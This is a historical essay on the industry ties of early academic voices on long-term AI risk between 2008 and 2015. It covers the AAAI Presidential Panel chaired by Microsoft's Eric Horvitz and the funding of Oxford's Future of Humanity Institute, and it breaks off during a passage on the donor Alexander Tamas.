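# Industry ties among early academic voices on long-term AI risk, 2008 to 2015

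## The claim of academic origins and what counts as an industry tie

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than today's will cause catastrophe or escape human control. The idea is older than the companies that now lead AI research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the moral consequences of automation in 1960. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists both texts among the forerunners of the field. Research centres, conferences and steady funding came much later, mostly between 2005 and 2015.

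The heads of leading AI companies now voice the same worry, which has started an argument about their motives. Some critics, including Kayser-Bril (2026) in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, hold that executives talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms. Defenders answer that academics studied the danger before industry was involved, so the worry cannot have begun as company hype. This historical claim can be tested against the events of 2008 to 2015.

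An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion" connects the two. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes it as computers beginning to design computers more intelligent than themselves. If each generation improves on the last, machines might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone has worked out how to keep control of them.

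The main events, in order:

- 2005: The philosopher Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, a small research group for large questions about humanity's prospects.
- 2008 to 2009: The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, holds its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Bart Selman of Cornell University chair it.
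- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found the AI company DeepMind in London.
- 2012: The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) starts at Cambridge, with a remit close to FHI's.
- January 2014: Google announces its purchase of DeepMind, along with an ethics board for AI.
- Spring 2014: A new non-profit, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), forms to work on risks from powerful technologies.
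- January 2015: FLI brings AI researchers and risk scholars together at a conference in Puerto Rico.
- December 2015: OpenAI's founders announce it as a non-profit AI research company.

*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives 2012 as the year CSER started, while Timelines Wiki says it launched in July 2013. The first date is probably for its founding and the second for its public opening.

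### What "before industry was involved" can mean

The claim comes in several versions, some stronger than others. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that "researchers and academics with zero corporate incentives", including themselves, gave warnings years before the AI companies existed. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace, who co-founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, recalls spending time in 2009 with people in California who worried about AI, before any of the prominent AI companies existed. The blog series *Diary of a Doomer* makes the claim most briefly, saying that AI safety came before Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

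All of these are true of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as firms, but none is true of Microsoft or Google, which were large companies employing AI researchers in 2008. The claim of academic origins therefore depends a good deal on what "before industry" means, and the phrase could mean at least three things.

On the loosest reading, the product reading, academics took up the subject before any company sold frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. This holds for the whole of 2008 to 2015. OpenAI released its first commercial product, a paid service giving developers access to its language model GPT-3, only in June 2020 (OpenAI, 2020). But the reading depends on the word "frontier", because companies already sold narrower kinds of AI. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman noted that practical applications were spreading faster, some on a large scale.

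The tie reading is stricter. On this reading, academics took up the subject before any company employed, funded or convened the people concerned. This can be false while the product reading is true, because companies hire people and pay for research long before they have anything to sell. OpenAI did so for four and a half years before it had a product. Microsoft employed one of the AAAI panel's two chairs more than a decade before GPT-3 went on sale. The programme for a July 2009 session on the panel's work at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI, 2009) lists his affiliation.

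On the influence reading, academics formed and published their views before any company's interest shaped what they said. This can be true even if the tie reading is false. People in medicine have considered this point for longer than computer scientists have. In *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the National Academies define a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on professional judgment, so a conflict can exist even if the interest sways no one. Medical journal editors similarly state in ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* that a relationship with a company does not always mean a problem with the paper.

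Defenders of academic origins need the influence reading. They conclude that the concern was sincere, or at least not a sales pitch, and the product reading supports only part of that. If no company sold frontier AI in 2010, nobody was promoting a frontier product to customers. But a young company also has to attract investors and recruits, and talk of world-changing machines might help with both well before the first sale. Evidence that the companies did not yet exist is stronger, since a firm cannot pay anyone before it is founded. For DeepMind, that evidence covers only the years before 2010, and it cannot rule out ties to Microsoft, which already existed.

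The National Academies say outsiders usually cannot reliably establish a person's motives, which is why rules on conflicts of interest look at circumstances. Historians have somewhat more evidence of whether a tie influenced someone, because the person's statements and their dates survive. If someone published a view before the tie began, the tie did not produce it. Historians can also compare people with and without ties at the same date, and ask whether the statement would have suited the company at all.

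In the best-documented cases of industry influence, such as tobacco and asbestos, the convenient message for the industry was that its product was safe. Critics of the AI companies argue that alarm is now the convenient message. A company employee who played down the danger in 2009 fits the tobacco pattern but fits the critics' argument poorly. An industry tie is therefore weak evidence for either side unless we also know whether the person played the danger up or down.

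Money can also shape a field without changing anyone's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes a process known as "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views already suit it, without trying to change their views. These scientists are sincere, but the funding helps them publish more, win promotion and come to represent the field, while others find it harder to keep going. Industry could therefore have shaped early AI risk research as a whole even if it changed no individual researcher's views. Proof of a person's sincerity, which defenders can often supply, does not fully answer the critic.

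In the claim that academics warned first, "academics" is at best shorthand for a mixed group of philosophers, independent writers and a few computer scientists. Yudkowsky did his early work outside any university, at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit he had co-founded in 2000. The group Grace met in 2009 had about twenty people locally, and she describes them as worried people and blog commenters. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman remembers the warnings at the time of the AAAI panel as coming from outside AI and striking the panel as alarmist. Some of those outsiders, such as Bostrom, were academics in other fields.

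### Kinds of tie

An industry tie is a link between a researcher or research body and a company. The *Declaration of competing interests*, a disclosure form from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), covers grants, consulting fees, travel to meetings, advisory boards, leadership roles (paid or not), stock and gifts from the previous 36 months. The table uses a shorter list, which is enough for the cases of 2008 to 2015, and ranks the ties by how directly each one gives a person a financial stake in a company's success. It includes personal gifts, which are not strictly industry ties, because people often mistake them for company money.

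| Tie | What it consists of | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | The person owns part of the company, or options on it | Direct: wealth moves with the company's value |
| Employment | The company pays a salary | Strong: income depends on the company's survival and goodwill |
| Paid advisory role | The company pays fees for advice | Moderate: depends on the fee and how long it lasts |
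| Company funding | The firm pays for research from its own accounts | Indirect: the money supports the work, usually through an institution |
| Personal gift | A wealthy individual pays from private funds | None in a company, unless other links exist |
| Unpaid organising role | The person chairs, convenes or advises without a fee | None from the role itself |
| Attendance | The person goes to the same meeting as company staff | None, beyond perhaps a travel bill |

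This order mostly follows the National Academies' reasoning. They consider larger gains more likely to influence people, and single out shares in small companies, whose value can multiply or vanish because of one result. They worry more about payments that raise a person's own income than about money that goes to a department under institutional oversight. They also worry more about long, close relationships than brief ones, so a seat on an advisory board counts for more than a single speaking fee.

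The ranking has weaknesses. A salaried researcher at a giant firm may gain almost nothing from any one public statement, while a small university group may depend completely on one company's grant. The company's business also matters. FHI took money from Amlin, a reinsurance firm, for work on risk models in insurance, and a reinsurer has no obvious reason to want people either frightened of AI or calm about it. Stake is also different from power, since an unpaid chair can decide who speaks, which questions come up and how the summary reads. When the chair is also a company employee, one person has both the salary and control of the agenda, and a table with one row for each tie will understate their combined effect.

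Personal gifts cause the most confusion. FHI owed its start to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave money to Oxford in 2005. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes his gift as the largest the university had then received. Martin made his fortune in computing, but he gave his own money, and Bostrom received no share in any company's profits from it. A gift is harder to classify when the donor still owns shares in an AI firm, since the recipient may hope for a second gift and the donor may have views about the firm. OpenAI's first backers included individuals such as Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and two companies, Amazon Web Services and Infosys (Fortune, 2015).

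Suppose two researchers publish the same warning in 2013, that a self-improving AI could escape human control. Ruth is a philosopher who once spoke at a two-day workshop run by an AI start-up; her university paid the train fare. Daniel is a computer scientist who advises the same start-up for a monthly fee and owns one per cent of it. If the claim of academic origins means that early academic voices had no industry ties, both are counterexamples, since a company convened Ruth's workshop and paid Daniel. But only Daniel's tie gives a reader much reason for suspicion, because only he gets richer if investors take the warning as a sign that the start-up's technology is powerful. Suppose also that Daniel published the same warning in 2006, before the start-up existed. His shares cannot have led him to that view, though he may well have got them because of it.

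Researchers who count ties across whole fields use blunter rules. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) define any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but stress that having a conflict does not mean acting on it. They found at least one industry author on 27.65% of 58,687 natural language processing papers. The yearly share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, which gives a rough sense of what was normal in a neighbouring field. A computer scientist with a company co-author in 2009 was in the minority, but not unusual.

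How common industry ties appear can depend heavily on whether one counts individuals or groups. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) looked for funding, collaboration and employment links between 1,210 authors and four technology companies. It found such ties for 21% of the authors but 49% of the 295 papers, because one tied author was enough to count a paper as tied. The same applies to panels and conferences. One Microsoft employee makes the AAAI panel "tied to industry", but that label doesn't show how many of its members had ties.

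The study also suggests that public records can miss industry ties. For journal editors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues could check public data against the editors' own CVs, and the public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. These editors are recent scholars in a field where people actively investigate company funding. Hardly anyone was investigating it in 2009, so the absence of a public record of payment from around then is weak evidence that nobody paid.

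## The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009 and its chair from Microsoft Research

The AAAI panel is the earliest of the main cases from 2008 to 2015. Eric Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, commissioned it while he was president of the AAAI, as a one-year study of the long-term effects of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Horvitz was open about his employer. The interim report that he and Selman issued in August 2009 has his Microsoft email address under the title, and Microsoft Research lists the report among its publications.

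### How the panel worked

Horvitz and Selman posted a broad charge for the panel on the AAAI's website. Members had to consider when machines might match or surpass human abilities, respond to concerns about loss of human control, and consider whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems. They also had to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures", a phrase that sounds slightly sceptical but leaves the question open. The blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (August 2009) reproduced the charge and found it more ambitious than the press coverage had suggested.

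The panel had twenty-five members, including its two chairs, and was divided into three subgroups. David McAllester led the subgroup on the pace of progress and control, which dealt with long-term AI risk. Milind Tambe led one on disruptive advances, mostly in the shorter term, and David Waltz led one on ethics and law. After several months of phone calls and emails, nineteen of the twenty-five met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. Press reports gave the date as 25 February, but the AAAI's own dates are more likely to be right. Several members presented highlights at the IJCAI conference in July, and the interim report followed in August.

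In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to agree on safeguards for recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes between organisms, after they had halted some of their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose the place mainly because it was pleasant, and partly because of the 1975 meeting. They stressed that the two situations differed, since the biologists had faced a sudden new power and a moratorium, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own researchers found somewhat disappointing.

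When Horvitz and Selman reprinted the panel's interim report in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, they described the final version as not yet issued, and it may never have appeared. Most of what outsiders know about the panel's conclusions therefore comes from its two chairs.

Neither the interim report nor the AAAI's page on the panel names a funder. The costs were probably small, since most of the work took place by phone and email, and the AAAI may have paid for the meeting. The only company money visibly linked to the study is Horvitz's salary. Nothing in the published material suggests that Microsoft requested or paid for the panel, but in material from 2009, the lack of any mention is only weak evidence that it didn't.

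### Members and employers

The AAAI's list of panel members does not give their employers. IJCAI's programme for the July session, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), gives the affiliations of eight members, and Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009), from the same month, gives McAllester's.

| Member | Role | Employer in 2009 | Kind of employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Horvitz | Co-chair | Microsoft Research | Company |
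| Bart Selman | Co-chair | Cornell University | University |
| David McAllester | Led subgroup on pace and control | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Academic institute |
| Milind Tambe | Led subgroup on disruptive advances | University of Southern California | University |
| David Waltz | Led subgroup on ethics and law | Columbia University | University |
| Tom Dietterich | Member | Oregon State University | University |
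| Tom Mitchell | Member | Carnegie Mellon University | University |
| David Parkes | Member | Harvard University | University |
| Edwina Rissland | Member | University of Massachusetts Amherst | University |

That makes one company employee, seven people at universities and one at an academic institute. The table covers all five people who led any part of the study, four of whom were academics.

The other sixteen were Margaret Boden, Craig Boutilier, Greg Cooper, Tom Dean, Oren Etzioni, Barbara Grosz, Toru Ishida, Sarit Kraus, Alan Mackworth, Sheila McIlraith, Andrew Ng, Diana Spears, Peter Stone, Sebastian Thrun, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. Most were best known as university researchers. Dean, Etzioni, Ng and Thrun all worked for or founded technology companies at some point in their careers, but the panel's papers do not show which of them had such a tie in February 2009. Recording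 only a main employer could also miss a company tie. When Thrun spoke on a conference panel four years later, the chair's slides listed him at Udacity, Google and Stanford, according to Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, but that does not establish his affiliations in 2009.

At least one panelist therefore had a company tie. If all four of these men also had a company post or shares in a start-up at the time, and nobody else did, the total would be five out of twenty-five. Counting past jobs would raise it further, since Fortnow mentions that Waltz had once been his boss at NEC, the Japanese electronics company. On any of these counts, current company employees look like a minority on a mainly academic panel. But Horvitz, one of that minority, held the most powerful position. He commissioned the study, co-chaired it, co-wrote its only report and spoke about it to the press.

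The list is also narrow because it is made up of AI researchers, while the worry they met to assess came largely from other people. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on how to build machines that act morally, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended. The list also leaves out Yudkowsky and everyone from FHI, then four years old, including Bostrom.

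### What the members concluded

In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman described "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", as well as about a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. ("Singularity" is the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge's word for the point at which smarter-than-human machines bring change too fast for people to follow.) They treated hopes of utopia and fears of catastrophe as two versions of the same mistake, and wrote that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the nearer problems and benefits of AI.

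The subgroup on control also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It wanted to teach people outside the field about AI's promise and turn their attention to shorter-term problems that someone could act on.

The report gives little explanation of why the scientists felt comfortable. It mentions that members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but it gives no argument against the idea. The closest it comes to a reason is the field's slow progress, which is more relevant to when such machines might arrive than to what would happen if they did. The report uses Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, as its example of the utopian view. For the catastrophic view it cites only popular novels and films, although Bostrom and others had by then made the case in academic writing.

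Even so, panel members felt that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to reduce unexpected outcomes. Verifying here means showing in advance that a system will stay within certain limits in any situation. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a way to distinguish different kinds of self-improving system, so that researchers could work out how likely and how dangerous each would be. These requests suggest that the panel thought the idea unlikely but worth a few people's time.

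The panel's members did worry about some risks, including malicious software that could learn about its victims over long periods and act on what it learned. They recommended defensive research before any criminal tried it. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused costly harm, and raised the use of such systems in medical treatment and weapons targeting. They also worried about machines that appear to care for people but feel nothing, and recommended more work on AI methods that protect privacy.

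The panel agreed less on the large question than the word "overall" might suggest. McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, told Fortnow that the singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected a "chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself, in effect an intelligence explosion. This was a forecast rather than a warning, since Fortnow does not report him saying it would end badly, but a reader of the interim report would not guess that he held this view. Grosz (2015), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, summarised the panel's findings for another audience and included differences of opinion within the AI community about disruption, loss of control and dystopian or utopian futures, some of which the chairs' summary had understated.

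### Horvitz's motive and the press

Horvitz told John Markoff why he had called the panel in an interview for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). In the Deccan Herald's reprint, he spoke of "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people very concerned about intelligent machines, and said that AI scientists would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement. He thought that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the event in which some Christians believe God will carry the faithful up to heaven.

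This is consistent with the advice to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. In the same interview, however, Horvitz said the panel was looking for ways to guide research away from "a technological catastrophe", and that some work might belong in a high-security laboratory. These remarks make it harder to conclude that he wanted reassurance and set up the panel to provide it. According to *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…*, Markoff said he had learned the history of the singularity idea from Horvitz. A Microsoft researcher therefore helped bring I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to newspaper readers while explaining a panel that doubted it.

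The headline gave the opposite impression to the panel's report. Markoff did write that the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligences, but readers saw the worry first. Fortnow, who knew several of the members, thought the piece read a bit like bad science fiction.

### Alarm or reassurance

According to the hype argument, warnings of AI catastrophe serve AI companies by making their products look powerful or by inviting rules that favour them. If that is right, and industry leadership shapes what people say about AI danger, industry leaders should tend to raise alarm. The tobacco and asbestos cases suggest that they would tend to offer reassurance instead.

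The panel was reassuring about long-term AI risk, which is evidence against a general rule that people from industry exaggerate catastrophic risks. It is weaker evidence against the hype argument critics now make, which is about companies that raise money on the promise of AGI. Microsoft in 2009 made its money selling ordinary software, and talk of superintelligence would have done little to help its sales. A critic can accept that the panel was reassuring and still suspect the executives of the 2020s, whose incentives are different.

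The result fits the tobacco pattern but gives it little support. Most of the members were professors, and Selman recalls that AI researchers in general found the warnings exaggerated. If people with and without company ties held much the same view, the ties explain very little. Evidence of influence would be that members with ties were more sceptical than the rest, or that the chairs' draft changed what a subgroup had written. Horvitz and Selman published no votes, minutes or individual opinions. McAllester, an academic, did dissent in the direction one would expect if company ties influenced members' views, but his remarks to a friend are too little to establish a pattern.

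Some of the findings also seem unlikely to have come from a panel serving a software company's interests. Mitchell left Asilomar wanting to be more outspoken about the vast amounts of data that organisations collect on people's private lives. The report covered this issue in milder terms, as an opportunity for research, and also covered liability for harm.

A simpler explanation for the panel's reassurance is that AI professors had their own reasons to want a calm public, whether or not a company had ever paid them. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, told the New York Times that scientists should engage the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that framed the panel's successor at Stanford, asked how anxiety about loss of control might slow or shut down important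 AI research. If the public became frightened, university laboratories could lose grants and companies could lose customers. Because the profession and Microsoft both had an interest in reassuring the public, we cannot tell from the panel's conclusion which interest influenced it, if either did. The members may have reached that conclusion simply because the machines of 2009 did not impress them.

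If the claim of academic origins means that the early voices had no industry ties, the panel is a clear counterexample, because a Microsoft employee convened it when the main scientific society for AI took up long-term risk. But the panel was responding to an existing worry, so it should not be listed among early academic warnings. Horvitz himself explained that outsiders had become too loud to ignore. His job at Microsoft is not evidence that industry started the alarm either, since the panel he led mostly tried to calm it.

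### The reply from the worried, and Selman's later account

People who took the danger seriously complained mainly that the panel had published its conclusions without its reasons. The economist Robin Hanson, a sceptic about sudden leaps in AI, pressed the panel's view on Yudkowsky in online discussions. Yudkowsky answered that he had no evidence the members had gone beyond snap judgments, and that he would listen when someone laid out the arguments. Hanson thought this too convenient, since Yudkowsky had not written up his own case for the standard journals or asked any of the members for theirs. Both complaints seem fair, because the interim report lacks an argument and the people best placed to demand one had not made it easy for busy AI professors to engage with them.

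Two replies were printed with the 2012 version of the report. The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might come in the not so distant future, and that researchers should assume human-level machines were plausible and ask how long people could control them. He wrote that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, who popularised the idea of the singularity, was milder. He agreed with the panel that software that helps people and machines work together was valuable, considered it the most important safeguard, and saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness".

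AI researchers were already beginning to engage with the people they had called alarmist. At the 2013 IJCAI conference, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired a session on what would happen if AI succeeded. Bryson's list of speakers includes Anders Sandberg of FHI alongside Thrun and a former AAAI president.

Selman's 2015 slides recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the field needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. Selman attributed this mainly to machine perception, which had begun to work after more than fifty years of effort. Researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that another system would supply sights and sounds, but no system had done so. Selman said that Stanley, the robot car of 2005, drove more or less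 "blind". Once systems could see and hear, all those older methods became useful at once. He also pointed to deep learning, which trains large layered networks on large amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power, and he noted that the field had not predicted its success.

Selman listed the commercial interest of Google, Facebook and Baidu, on a scale new to the field, among the factors that had sped up progress. Industry may therefore have changed academic opinion by helping to build systems that made the old scepticism harder to hold. Disclosure forms don't cover this kind of influence, but a researcher who changes his mind because the machines have improved is responding to evidence.

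Selman worked at Cornell when he co-wrote the sceptical report and still gave Cornell as his affiliation when he described the change, so a new employer cannot explain the difference. Horvitz, the co-chair employed by Microsoft, sounded closer to the 2009 position in his Stanford memo. He included loss of control in a list of eighteen topics for study, but wrote that anxieties about it "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and expected missed opportunities to go on outweighing the concerns. The contrast is suggestive, but two men writing for different occasions provide limited evidence.

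Selman's views on what to do had changed less. He saw no consensus among AI researchers and doubted that they could copy the biologists of 1975, who had been able to contain particular experiments. He thought a ban on autonomous lethal drones might win agreement, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars also needed autonomy. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, either as provable limits on their behaviour or as separate AI modules that monitor them. The panel had asked for similar research in 2009, while telling the public not to worry.

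## Who paid for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2015

In 2009, while the AAAI panel was advising calm, Nick Bostrom began writing a book at Oxford about existential risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known academic warning about AI of the period. Bostrom wrote it as director of FHI, so FHI's accounts are an obvious place to check whether companies funded the early academic case for worrying about AI.

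### The accounts

Most of the figures come from a footnote in the final report by Sandberg, who worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed.

| Source | Amount | Period | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford, first grant and extensions | £1.3 million | 2006 to 2012 | A personal fortune made in computing, paid through the university |
| The same school's Future of Technology programme | £1.2 million | 2012 to 2014 | University money from Martin and possibly other donors |
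| A private donor to that programme | £225,000 | 2012 to 2014 | Personal gift |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million | 2013 to 2016 | Company money |
| A small number of private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 | Personal gifts |

Sandberg says that 60% of the funding from 2005 to 2016 came from Martin's school, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The five sums in the table add up to £4.385 million, which would make the shares about 57%, 21% and 22%. If the £760,000 from individuals already includes the £225,000, the total is £4.16 million and the shares are 60%, 22% and 18%. These are closer to Sandberg's figures, so Sandberg probably counted this way and rounded.

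His three percentages add up to 100, so they exclude public grants, which FHI certainly received. Its first major project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008 on European Union money and examined the ethics of enhancing human abilities. FHI shared the Oxford part, on improving thinking and memory, with the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The percentages also omit a Leverhulme Trust grant for work on population ethics and two 2015 awards, €2 million from the European Research Council and $1.8 million from FLI. Sandberg gives no sum for ENHANCE, so his figures don't allow an exact correction, but any correction would lower Amlin's share.

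The insurer Amlin's share was much larger during the years it was paying. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) asked FHI's manager about its finances. (Beckstead also worked at FHI, and warned readers that he might be inclined to ask easy questions.) The institute's budget for the previous year was about £700,000. More than 80% of the money came from "industry and academic funders" through two large projects, one due to end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. Those dates fit the Future of Technology programme and the Amlin project. Amlin probably paid about 43% of FHI's budget in the year before *Superintelligence* came out, assuming it spread its £0.9 million evenly over three years, at £300,000 a year.

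Sandberg places the programme's £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, while the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* dates the funding from 2011 to 2015. The same figures make the longer period more likely. Over four years, £1.2 million comes to £300,000 a year. Adding Amlin's £300,000 gives 86% of the 2014 budget, which agrees with "more than 80%". Over three years, it comes to £400,000 a year, and the two projects would have used up the whole £700,000, leaving nothing for the private donors Ó hÉigeartaigh also mentioned.

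Outsiders at the time could see little of this. FHI wrote progress reports for its institutional funders, but Ó hÉigeartaigh said the funders had asked it not to keep them online. FHI would send them to individuals on request.

### James Martin and his school

Martin had worked at IBM and then built consultancies that helped large companies plan their computer systems. According to Ough's *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), he also became a futurist and wrote more than 100 books, including a Pulitzer-nominated one on how computerisation would change the world. By the time he took an interest in Oxford, he was living on his own island in Bermuda.

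In 2005 James Martin gave the university $100 million to set up the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School. Times Higher Education's *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* gives the amount in dollars. The environmental news site edie converted it to £71 million at the March 2009 exchange rate, which may be why Ough puts the gift at over £70 million. The Independent's *Computer tycoon’s $50m bequest secures Oxford research into sciences* gives £100 million, probably because someone mixed up the currencies. By edie's conversion, FHI's first grant of £1.3 million was less than 2% of Martin's gift.

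Bostrom learned of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's fundraising office. FHI staff liked to tell a story in which Oxford seated Bostrom with Martin at a donors' dinner and Bostrom won him over by talking about existential risk. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he can no longer remember which dinner happened when. But he had already met Martin, who put him in a documentary, and in every version of the story Bostrom was the one persuading Martin.

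Sandberg writes that Martin's role "cannot be overstated". Martin spoke up for FHI on his visits to Oxford and took a special interest in its research. He thought of the 21st century as a "make or break century" full of connected problems, which suited an institute that wanted to study them all. In *Ideas into Action*, the Oxford Martin School's report on its first ten years, the astronomer Martin Rees remembers him as an enthusiast for technology who knew it had a "dark side".

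According to the Institute for the Future's *Future Now*, the School funded most of its first institutes for three years, based on project outlines with clearly defined objectives. Its director, Ian Goldin, also wanted researchers to answer the "so what?" question and show how their findings could change the world. Within the School, FHI's job was to look out for long-term issues that the more specialised institutes would miss. None of this was specific to AI, and for several years FHI worked mainly on human enhancement.

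The second grant is harder to trace to Martin personally. In March 2009 he pledged another $50 million if other donors would match it. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) announced that they had, and listed well-known philanthropists, foundations and "several corporations" among the donors. Times Higher Education counted thirty donors of at least $1 million each, including the financier George Soros. The money went to 19 new projects. The newsletter lists FHI among the School's existing institutes, and it does not mention the Future of Technology programme, which started a year later. The programme's £1.2 million may have come from Martin's original gift or from the School's wider funds, which by then included some company money.

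The School was also linked to the technology business through its advisory council, which at the time of its ten-year report included Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Mark Shuttleworth, founder of the Ubuntu software project; and the chief executive of Vodafone. The School had supported 45 research teams, on subjects from vaccines to tropical forests. FHI's £2.5 million was about 5% of the £50 million that the School says it raised and invested over the decade. A council member could have affected what FHI, a small philosophy group, wrote about AI only by taking an unusual interest in it.

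### Amlin's question about shared models

Amlin asked FHI whether insurers' use of shared catastrophe models could cause a collapse like the financial crisis of 2007 to 2008. These models simulate large numbers of possible disasters and estimate the losses. Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes need them to set prices because the worst disasters are too rare to judge from past claims alone. Much of the industry relies on the same few models, which are imperfect, so a flaw in one could lead many companies to underestimate the same danger, charge too little to cover it and hold too little money in reserve. When the disaster comes, they may fail together, along with the reinsurers that insure them.

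The Oxford Martin School's *FHI & Amlin join forces to understand systemic risk* (30 May 2013) announced that Amlin would pay for three full-time researchers and a project leader to work under Bostrom's direction for three years. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that one researcher cost £77,000 a year, including travel and a share of administration, so four people would cost about £308,000 a year. That is close to the £300,000 a year implied by Sandberg's total, so Amlin seems to have paid roughly what the work cost.

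Sandberg believes this was the first collaboration with industry in the history of Oxford's philosophy department. FHI had already had contact with insurers through Peter Taylor, a research associate who had started the Lighthill Risk Network some years earlier to bring scientific knowledge of risk to insurance and financial firms.

The research had very little to do with AI. FHI and Amlin studied the biases of people who use models and the hidden assumptions in the models. At the project's first conference, in February 2014, experts in ecology, psychology, economics and other fields compared how whole systems can fail when their parts seem sound (Oxford Martin School, 2014). A working party of 30 academics and industry practitioners produced a white paper in November 2015 (Oxford Martin School, *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models*, 2015). The collaboration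 also produced a method for scoring systemic risk. Sandberg took part, although MS Amlin's *Computer models*, on the insurer's website, says he had known nothing about insurance until a couple of years before.

He later judged the work useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI, which handed it to another Oxford institute. Amlin's money therefore took researchers' time away from existential risk. It may also have helped Bostrom's AI research indirectly, even if Amlin had no interest in AI, because the new industry funding let FHI hire a project manager and an administrator who doubled as his assistant.

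### Alexander Tamas and the donors without names

Alexander Tamas, a German technology investor, was the private donor with the clearest link to AI. According to *Alexander Tamas* (Future of Life Institute), he worked on technology mergers at Goldman Sachs in London, then became a partner at the investment firm DST, where he led early investments in Facebook, Twitter, Alibaba and other internet companies. He later founded Vy Capital, which manages well over $5 billion according to *Alexander Tamas* (Berggruen Institute), though most of that belongs to endowments and other institutions.

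Alexander Tamas's dates at DST are less certain. Zonebourse's investor data page, *Alexander Tamas*, lists him as a partner at DST Global from 2008 to 2013, but it also wrongly lists him as the founder of FHI, which makes the dates less trustworthy. If the dates are right, he was still at DST when FHI began recruiting for the post named after him.

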